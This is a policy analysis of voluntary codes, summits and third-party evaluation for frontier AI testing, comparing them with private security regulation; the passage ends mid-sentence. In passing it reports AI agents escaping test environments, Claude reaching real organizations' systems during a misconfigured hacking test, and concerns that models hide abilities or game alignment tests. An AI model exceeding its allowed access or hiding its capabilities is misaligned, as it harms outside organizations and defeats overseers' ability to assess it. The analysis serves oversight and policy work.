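On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump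 and his chief of staff.

Clayton is the closest thing to the promised overseer. But the job Trump announced is to coordinate federal policy and talk to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others, which does not obviously include checking whether Meta has hired an auditor. The Force has no budget or legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it could not make Meta answer.

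Trump does not appear to have appointed the ten-person committee. He may regard the Force as a substitute, but its six known members are all government officials.

Some of these officials have real powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The investigation could put more pressure on the two companies than anything in the Joint Commitment. Investigating METR is riskier, because the third layer depends on outsiders willing to test dangerous models. Some evaluators may avoid the most sensitive tests if working with a developer can draw them into a federal investigation.

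### What the Paris Call promises

Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published the same text as the Paris Declaration. It is broader than the Joint Commitment and gives some duties to governments as well as companies. However, each of its main promises about testing and incidents has wording that lets a signatory do less.

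| Subject | Promise | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | "building on existing frameworks" |
| Published findings | Publish evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the repository "could encompass" test results |
| Independent evaluators | Support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
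| Shutdown mechanisms | Be able to shut down a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Incident reporting | Share information about serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The common framework is meant to cover loss of control over a model and misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shared methods would be an improvement, because an outsider can't easily compare two companies' system cards when each company has run different tests. But no organization has the job of writing the framework, and there is no deadline. The signatories only recognize that existing networks, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, "can play" a role.

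Publishing results in one format would help in the same way. But the word "non-sensitive" is a problem, because the developer will usually decide what is sensitive. The Paris Call would not have prevented Anthropic's redactions to METR's October review, for example.

The promise on independent evaluators is even weaker. It uses the word "appropriate" twice, and its closing reference to existing practices makes them an acceptable standard. A company that gives evaluators a week with the public version of its model could continue to do so.

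The firmest promise is that developers will have a way to shut down a model, though they do not say when they would use it. The promise applies during training and internal use, when the public can't see what a model is doing and the EU's powers may not apply. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release models for download. For these models, the promise covers only the copies the company runs itself, because it can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Developers also "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, but do not promise any particular measure against it.

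The signatories agree that early warning of incidents is essential, but they do not name an agency to receive reports or set a deadline for making them. This is a serious omission, given that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

The signatories' strongest promise by far is to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized, under those authorities' supervision and with independent evaluation. If Canada, for example, adopted a demanding testing standard, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have promised to follow it. The promise has no effect where a government has no standard. The Montreux Document has a similar weakness, because its good practices have no effect until a government adopts them.

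Governments also committed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns, and recognized that their laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six states and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds Sakana AI of Japan.

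The Dutch list is the better one to use because the Netherlands signed the document, and its foreign ministry is unlikely to have named three other governments by mistake. Stanciuc's article came out about nine hours after the Dutch page, so Sakana AI could have joined in that time, but a later list should also have included the three extra states. The best count is therefore nine states and nine companies, with Sakana AI as a possible tenth company. The two lists agree on the largest developers.

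The United States and China did not sign, although Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. Germany and Italy did not sign either, so only four of the G7 countries did. Switzerland, which is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva, is also missing.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment but not the Paris Call. Microsoft did the reverse. Amazon signed neither, nor did any Chinese developer. It is not clear why these American companies did not sign the Paris Call. They can't object to voluntary promises in general, because all of them had signed the Seoul commitments, which are more demanding in some respects. One guess is that some saw little benefit in signing a French document that their own government had not joined.

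Trump's general attitude to international cooperation on AI is better known. In September, after agreeing with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, he said he had not wanted to do more "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

### CeSIA's criticism

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) said the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also points out that the Call contains no shared limits on risk. Its wording supports both points. It sets no penalty for breaking a promise and names no body to decide whether a company has broken one.

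A shared limit would be a level of danger at which every signatory had to respond in the same way. Common tests alone would not create one. Each developer sets its own thresholds, as the cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview showed, so two companies could measure a risk in the same way and still respond differently.

Macron described the meeting more positively, saying that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent and public evaluation, on sharing alerts after serious incidents, and on making developers more responsible. A defender could add that governments can't set a common limit until they have a common way of measuring the risk. That order is sensible, but the signatories have not set a date for either step.

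The Paris Call also falls short of what one of its signatories had asked for. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. He said companies should not be left to handle AI safety alone. Five months later, the signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would be useful.

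### What Washington has done outside these agreements

The US government has much stronger ways to influence developers than either agreement provides, and in 2026 it used several of them.

In June the US government issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both models offline to comply, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. The company did not think the potential security issue the government had raised justified the step. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) identifies the legal basis as export controls, which the Commerce Department applied on 12 June. The models returned on 1 July.

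No voluntary code has ever taken a released frontier model off the market, but the government did so with a single directive, even though Anthropic objected. The episode did little, however, to establish a testing norm. A norm would let developers know in advance which tests to run and which results would block a release, whereas Anthropic was responding to a concern about models it had already released.

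Other governments also had no part in the decision. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the danger of frontier models, but criticized their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He warned that US companies could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said the episode showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be if they lost access to advanced models. Cutting off access can protect people abroad from a dangerous model, but it can also make their governments less willing to rely on American judgments about safety.

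Access before release is a gentler method. According to Lawfare, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement, but soon afterwards OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's models will find it hard to refuse such a request.

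Early access would let government evaluators see a model while the developer can still change it, so it could become the core of a serious testing regime. Outsiders can't tell how close the framework comes to that. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about it.

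The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model, not testing. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

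The judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

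The State Department used its purchasing power to push security companies into the Association, but the Pentagon used the same kind of power to penalize a developer for insisting on its own limits. A developer that depends on defense contracts now has a reason to avoid any safety commitment that could restrict what the military does with its models.

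## Switzerland as convenor and the Geneva AI summit of 2027

Switzerland has no comparable power over AI developers, but it will host a meeting at which governments and companies could agree on testing. The Geneva AI Summit, the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

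### The plan for June 2027

In August 2026, the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the summit's theme. The council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for everyone, and "fostering trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI.

The cabinet also appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help shape the program, recruit senior participants and encourage initiatives that could come out of the summit. CERN's member states fund the laboratory jointly, so she has long experience of getting governments to cooperate, though not of getting companies to accept rules.

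In papers for the cabinet, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the environment and communications ministry (UVEK) and the FDFA (EDA in German) estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million francs. Britain had spent about 43 million francs on its summit and France about 11 million. The ministries proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government, which would save several million francs in security and protocol. They also wanted to hold the summit alongside AI for Good, a UN agency's annual conference in Geneva.

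Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, predicted that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He may be right, since drafting a code is cheap, but overseeing one is a continuing expense. Six million francs would fund the private security Association for only about three years at its 2024 level of spending.

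Sponsors will pay part of the Geneva summit's costs. Before the New Delhi summit, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had offered 2.5 million francs. The cabinet says that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. That promise would matter more if the Geneva summit negotiated rules for companies. IBM, which signed the Seoul commitments, was among the firms interested in taking part and providing support.

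### Whether a testing code is on the agenda

Neither the cabinet's announcement nor *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Federal Office of Communications' summit page, mentions a testing code or any other commitment for companies to sign. The stated aim is "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit.

The agenda could still change, since OFCOM describes the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments. OFCOM also plans preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Supporters of a code should probably propose it in these consultations.

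But the summit is less than seven months away, and the private security Code took 22 months. Companies could sign a quickly drafted text, as they did at the White House, but it would probably have similar gaps. A more realistic result would be an agreement to start talks, with a convenor and a deadline.

Swiss officials have described a modest role for their country. Thomas Schneider, the OFCOM ambassador who works on the summit, told the New Delhi meeting that "we will only be the facilitators". Schneider (2026) also said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that no single institution or instrument could govern AI. He compared AI to engines, which societies control through thousands of technical, legal and social norms.

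A testing code could be one of those norms. But Schneider plans to look first for areas where participants already share a vision and want to make progress. A code would therefore need support from developers or major governments before Switzerland took it up. The private security industry provided that support in 2008 by asking for a code.

Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members of every group in the Swiss parliament were demanding that the summit focus on global AI risks. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wants an international agreement on extreme risks, with standards and independent testing. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, complains that developers still largely check their own models. He suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become an AI testing body whose findings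 are recognized internationally.

Andrey says the cabinet hesitated at first but now recommends accepting the members' motion. A motion binds the Swiss government only if both chambers of parliament pass it, and it can't bind a foreign developer. Still, a respected testing institute would let Switzerland offer more than a venue.

### What the consultations asked for

Swiss officials received a long list of requests from two consultations in the spring of 2026. GenAI Zürich, which runs an AI conference, and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and peace, held a roundtable of 42 people on 1 April and collected 55 written submissions. Their *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) records clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation.

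Contributors asked for a few tools that people could keep using after the summit, such as audit templates, incident-reporting formats, red-teaming protocols and evaluation benchmarks. Several also wanted a Swiss certificate or trust label. The organizers recommended creating a follow-up mechanism before the summit.

Red-teaming protocols and benchmarks could become the technical part of a testing norm. But they were a small part of the list, which had more on AI literacy, adoption by small firms and open infrastructure. The roundtable also included few of the companies that a testing code would cover. Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia were represented, but the participant list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

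OFCOM co-hosted the second consultation, an online workshop on 6 May, with an Indian university center and the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, campaign groups, academics and investors that works on free expression and privacy. More than 65 people from five regions joined. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), participants' most common priority was to base the summit on human rights, including companies' responsibilities. They also asked for money to help civil society groups from poorer countries attend.

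Participants wanted a public register of commitments, each with a named owner and a timeline, followed by mid-cycle reviews and some form of independent monitoring. The North American group also discussed annual reviews and formal accountability procedures for named members, modeled on the Initiative's own, but accepted that a simple tracker might be a more achievable first step.

These requests come closer to the Association's work than the April ones. A register would have been useful after Seoul, when METR ended up doing the counting. Switzerland could run one cheaply and without needing any power over developers. But a register only works for promises specific enough to check, so it would do little for those qualified by a phrase like "where appropriate".

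OFCOM told the workshop that it wanted more continuity between summits and was considering how to institutionalize the series without duplicating existing forums. It has not said what form this would take.

### Proposals to reuse the Montreux method

The Stimson Center's 2024 study is the clearest proposal to apply the private security model to technology. It argues from the example of private security that private companies and proxies operating in cyberspace can be governed, although many people assume they cannot.

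It recommends a forum of governments, companies and civil society, a code of conduct for those operating in cyberspace, and outside audits like those security companies undergo. The forum would also help governments apply the 11 voluntary norms on responsible behavior in cyberspace that UN members have adopted. For example, there could be a central platform for sharing information about incidents.

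The Montreux method suits cyberspace better than AI testing, because drafters there could restate existing law and build on the UN norms. But the study's evidence that the method works is weaker than its recommendations suggest. It relies on Penel and Petersohn's research, which did not measure implementation. It also reports a modest record for the Association, with 33 complaints since 2015 leading to findings of violations by six companies.

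The study also contains a warning for any convenor. The Montreux Document Forum held plenary meetings from 2014 to 2021 but had not met in person since. Governments continued to join, but regulators lost a chance to compare problems face to face.

Britain and France have tried a similar approach with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. They launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 with a declaration. More than 20 states supported it, as did companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. At a second conference, in Paris in April 2025, about two dozen states backed a voluntary code of practice for governments. The code covers how states regulate the trade and how they buy and use the tools, under the headings of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

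Like the Montreux Document, the code addresses states that are both customers and regulators, which can use contracts and export licenses to influence sellers. It also resembles the Document in having no inspector and no penalties. The main results by April 2025 were two texts. Israel, one of the industry's most important home states and the home of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, was not among the supporters of either text when it was launched.

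The Pall Mall Process also shows that a convenor doesn't have to be neutral to produce a text. Its convenors, Britain and France, both have intelligence services with an interest in hacking tools, yet other states and companies came. A neutral host might have had more success with Israel, but a government that wants to protect an industry has reasons to stay away whoever hosts the talks.

### Why Swiss proposals for AI look to banks

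Neither the Stimson study nor the Pall Mall Process is aimed at frontier developers. Two Swiss proposals that do deal with extreme AI risks are modelled on bank regulation. Andrey wants Geneva to do for AI what Basel, home of the international committee on banking supervision, has done for banks. Daniel Stauffacher, the founder of ICT4Peace, makes the comparison in more detail.

His choice is interesting because ICT4Peace knows the private security model well. Its representative at the April roundtable, Buzatu, led the drafting of the Code.

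Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, starts from the financial crisis of 2008. Governments responded by agreeing on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, including extra capital and closer supervision. They left most other banking rules to each country. He proposes three layers for AI:

1. **A binding agreement on extreme risks.** It would cover loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations that also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a threshold 10 to 100 times lower.
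2. **Voluntary technical cooperation.** This would include shared methods for evaluation and red-teaming, common formats for incident reports, and mutual recognition of assessments.
3. **National discretion over everything else.** Each state would set its own rules on matters such as deployment, data and industrial policy.

A testing code would fit the second layer, which Stauffacher wants to build now without waiting for a treaty. For the first layer, he argues that most countries will refuse binding rules unless they also get access to AI, for example through open models and shared computing centers. Otherwise the rules would look like an attempt by the leading countries to keep others out.

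The bank model is attractive for testing because a bank supervisor can demand records, inspect a bank and order it to hold more capital. The Association has nothing like these powers. But bank standards also start as soft law, because the Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

The Basel Committee's standards work largely because its members are the central banks and supervisors that already regulate the world's largest banks. Switzerland hosts the committee, but its location does not make banks comply. A similar committee in Geneva would need members with authority over OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The EU's AI Office has some of this authority, and the American and Chinese governments could give it to their own agencies.

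### Whether Swiss neutrality helps

Geneva is an easy place to gather governments. The city has 43 international organizations and 184 permanent diplomatic missions (Abifadel, Djima and Hamilton, *Multistakeholder Approaches to AI Governance in Geneva*, 2025). In July 2026 the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought representatives of more than 170 countries there (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). American and Chinese officials also chose Geneva for trade talks in May 2025.

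Swiss officials have relevant experience as well. Schneider led the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which involved 55 countries, though not China. The foreign ministry can also draw on the private security talks. *Genf als Bühne*, an interview with Schneider published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), presents Switzerland as hoping to mediate fairly between the great power blocs.

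Companies are harder to bring to Geneva. Abifadel and colleagues, working in partnership with Microsoft, interviewed 20 people but got only one from the private sector, despite trying for more. Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at the UN dialogue (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher who attended several events that week, said the forum had still "left industry and citizens outside the room" (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2026). Geneva's diplomats would be useful for a text that states sign, like the Montreux Document, but a company code also needs the developers.

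Switzerland has little leverage over leading AI developers. Google has a large engineering office in Zurich, but no leading developer is headquartered in the country. The main Swiss model, Apertus, is an open model from two public universities and is not at the frontier. The Swiss government also buys too little AI for its contracts to influence developers the way US State Department contracts influenced security companies. A Swiss statute like the one on private security would therefore not cover most leading developers.

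Swiss neutrality is also now disputed. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow and said Switzerland was no longer neutral. This dispute would be a serious problem for talks on military AI that needed Russia's participation. It matters less for a testing code, because no leading frontier AI developer is Russian and the American and Chinese governments still met in Geneva after the sanctions.

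The United States is a bigger obstacle. The Trump administration wants to protect the American lead in AI, and a neutral host can't change that. UVEK and EDA noted that Vice President Vance promised in Paris in 2025 to do everything to defend that lead. The Swiss government would also struggle to put pressure on Washington. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which it agreed to cut to 15% that November.

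Some contributors to the April consultation thought that Switzerland should stop emphasizing neutrality and that its real asset is the credibility of institutions such as its financial regulator. Another argued that Switzerland is credible as a neutral convenor only if it actively engages China.

The second point seems right for a testing code. The large American developers have already made promises to the White House, at Seoul or in Paris, so a neutral host adds little if only they attend. Alibaba and DeepSeek have made none of these promises. If Switzerland could get them to accept the same evaluation methods as OpenAI and Google, it would have used its neutrality to achieve something that the French and American hosts did not.

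### Singapore and other possible hosts

Participants in the April consultation named Singapore as a natural partner for Switzerland, but it could also be a rival convenor. Singapore has more experience than Switzerland in testing AI. Its government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022, and later set up an AI safety institute. It also brought together the researchers behind the Singapore Consensus. American and Chinese technology companies have major offices in Singapore, which has good relations with both governments.

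Singapore is not clearly more neutral than Switzerland, since it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. It has no more power over the leading developers than Switzerland does, and it lacks Geneva's concentration of diplomats and campaign groups. Its government also restricts protest and political campaigning, which could deter civil society groups from joining a body based there. That would be a serious weakness if the body, like the Association, gave those groups a third of the board seats.

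The United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, has money and good relations with Washington and Beijing. But it is home to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, two signatories of the Seoul commitments, so it would be negotiating rules for its own developers. Japan told OFCOM it was interested in hosting a later summit. As a close American ally, it would probably find it harder to attract Chinese companies.

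Switzerland and Singapore could share the work. Singapore's testing specialists could lead on evaluation methods, and Geneva could host the membership talks and any complaints body. This would use Singapore's technical experience without requiring civil society groups to base their work there.

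## What carries over from private security to AI testing

Whoever hosts talks on AI testing will have to decide which parts of the private security system to copy. The table compares that system with AI developers' voluntary promises since 2023 and with the EU code, which is backed by law.

| Question | Private security | Voluntary AI promises | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part, and who votes? | 189 companies, ten governments and about 60 civil society groups, with equal power for each group | Six to 20 companies per text; no voting body | 21 companies; outsiders could comment on drafts but not vote |
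| How precise are the duties? | Detailed on force, training and records | Mostly general; each company sets its own thresholds | Four kinds of risk to evaluate and a report to the AI Office |
| Who checks? | Auditors whom the companies pay, and about ten staff in Geneva | Evaluators whom the developer invites | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| What follows a breach? | Usually a private discussion; sometimes expulsion and lost contracts | Bad publicity | Possible fines, restrictions or recall; none known so far |
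| What about companies outside? | They carry on unless a client or a law requires membership | They carry on | The act still covers them in Europe |

An AI association could copy the rules in the private security column almost word for word, but they would not have the same effects in an industry with different customers, fewer companies and failures that are harder to see.

### Little law or settled method to build on

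Governments at Montreux could agree quickly because they were restating duties they already had. Few states have any law on testing AI models, so outside the EU and, to a lesser extent, California, a convenor would have to negotiate most duties from scratch.

A Swiss document on AI testing could start from the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several large American developers have already signed. But the US government opposed that code, so it might object to the same duties in a Swiss document.

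Drafters would also have to decide what counts as a proper test. The private security Code took its firearms rule from United Nations principles for police, and nobody disputes what firing a gun means. There is no equivalent standard for some of the most serious AI risks. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" developers is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

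Even a good test can become useless within months. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. If a code had required those tests by name, Anthropic could have complied fully while learning very little from them.

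A testing code should name the risks and let a technical panel choose and replace the tests. The Association's board has a similar power to recognize audit standards, but the Association works slowly. Its members amended the Code in 2021, 11 years after the first companies signed it. The technical panel would probably have to revise its tests several times a year.

### Few companies, and each one hard to lose

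The Association is large enough to lose a few members without shrinking much. It removed two companies in the third quarter of 2025, about 1% of its membership, and had 172 members at the end of the quarter. The Joint Commitment has six signatories, so it would lose 17% of them if one company left. If Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, is not counted as an AI developer, losing one developer would mean losing 20% of them.

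If an association of six developers expelled one, it would lose about a sixth of its income from dues and perhaps its oversight of a larger share of the world's most capable models. Its board would therefore have a strong reason not to expel anyone, and a developer that knew this could bargain over every finding against it.

Customers of AI developers also have fewer alternatives. A mining company that drops one guard company can usually hire another nearby. A business can often switch AI models quickly, but only a handful of developers make the best ones, so a government that excluded two of them would have few left to choose from.

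AI developers are easier to inspect because there are so few of them. The Association had about ten staff to monitor 177 companies, whereas a staff of that size could provide at least one full-time inspector for each of six developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that came close to this level of scrutiny. In one month, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The Association has never examined so much of its industry so closely. But all four developers took part voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide could have declined.

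### Weaker pressure from buyers

The State Department could push security companies into the Association because it buys a lot of high-risk guarding. Governments buy a smaller share of AI, which developers sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so losing a government contract would usually hurt a developer less than it would hurt a company that guards embassies.

Large private customers could add pressure by writing tests into their contracts, as some clients of security companies have done with the Code. But they would probably check mainly what matters to them, like the State Department with its guards. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data or make expensive mistakes, but has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

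A government can also use its contracts to weaken safety limits, as the Pentagon tried to do in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Failures that leave no outward sign

When a guard shoots someone, there is often a witness or a video. A developer that tests a model badly may harm nobody at the time, and its system card can look much like one for a well-tested model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that even a serious failure can stay hidden for a long time. An outside partner had built hacking tests in which Claude was supposed to attack simulated systems with no internet connection. A configuration mistake connected Claude to the internet, and it gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

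Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and disclosed three such incidents in July 2026. In August, employees gathering material for METR found the records that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though the company had all the evidence. A test that was merely too short or too easy would have been even harder to notice.

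A complaints procedure is less useful for AI than for private security, because it depends on somebody knowing that something went wrong. Inspectors would have to look for failures themselves.

Digital records would make that easier. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged records. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Investigators can't go back over a shooting at a checkpoint in this way. A testing code should require developers to keep complete records and let the evaluator search them, so that the company isn't the only one able to check.

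### What METR could and could not establish

A company's overall argument that its models are safe is harder to judge. METR's review of 20 October 2026 examined one such argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic made eight claims about the danger of its models acting against its wishes. Two of these were that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally was very unlikely. Anthropic listed several limitations, including that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

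Jurkovic and colleagues read the company's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They could therefore establish several things that an ordinary reader could not:

- Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance would become weaker as models improved.
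- The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The last finding is especially useful for designing a code. The published report made the monitoring look better than the full report did, and only someone with both versions could discover this.

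The reviewers worked from the internal report alone and could not establish whether it was accurate or complete. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They could point out a weak argument but could not search Anthropic's records for examples the company had left out. They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

An evaluator can better judge a developer's claims when it has its own evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company if it had relied only on the company's report. It agreed partly because its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do research in key fields.

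METR now has much better access to Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. They also have company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

METR's November assessment shows what access can add. Anthropic's public report had said that AI sped up its research by a large amount, but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement made the acceleration sound smaller than the private one did,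 though it was not false.

Anthropic could not veto the November assessment, but it could redact confidential information. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A code could require a similar table from every evaluator, which would at least show readers where the gaps were. Much of the hidden evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain about what it meant.

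Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

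METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Anthropic also says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Neither point answers the objection about authority, but an association could partly answer it by making access a condition of membership, so that a developer could not dismiss a critical evaluator without breaking the association's rules.

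### A hypothetical complaint under copied rules

In a hypothetical case, six developers form an association whose code requires members to complete agreed biological and cyber tests with an outside evaluator before releasing a model. One developer joins and obtains a certificate. In March, with a rival about to launch, it releases a new model before finishing the cyber tests. A university researcher notices that the system card contains no cyber test results. She tries the public model, finds that it can carry out a simulated attack on a computer network, and complains to the association.

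Suppose first that the association has copied its rules from private security. The developer chose and paid its auditor, which correctly confirmed that the company had a written testing procedure, trained staff and proper records. But certification did not require an outsider to test any model, and the certificate lasts three years, long enough for the company to release many more models.

The developer does not have to tell the association that it is releasing a model early. Its next annual self-assessment may be months away, and even then it can truthfully say that it has a testing procedure.

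Under the private security rules, a complainant must have suffered harm or represent someone who has. If a researcher found that an AI developer had broken a promise but could not identify anyone harmed, her complaint would fail almost immediately. The secretariat could only use her information in its own monitoring.

Suppose criminals use the model to break into a hospital's records, and the hospital also complains to the association. The secretariat examines the developer's grievance procedure and, within 30 or 60 days, refers the hospital elsewhere or offers help with a settlement, but the association does not have to decide whether the developer skipped the tests.

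By then the model may be out of date. METR published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than ten weeks later, on 9 November.

Monitoring might achieve more. The secretariat could ask for an explanation, and the developer could reply in confidence that its own employees had tested the model enough. The secretariat could then arrange a visit, but it would learn little unless the developer also opened its records.

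The case then goes to a board with four directors from each group. Since there are only six developers, the accused company has a good chance of having a director on the board. If that director steps aside, three industry directors remain. The board needs two industry votes to act, so two rivals could block any action. Rivals might want to punish a competitor, but they might also worry about what an inspector would find in their own records.

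If the board does act, it can require the developer to finish the tests by an agreed date. The public may never learn of the decision, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime. If the developer refuses, the board can expel it, but the association will then lose a sixth of its members. The expelled developer will lose little unless its customers insist on membership.

### The same complaint under stronger rules

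The association could amend its rules in four ways:

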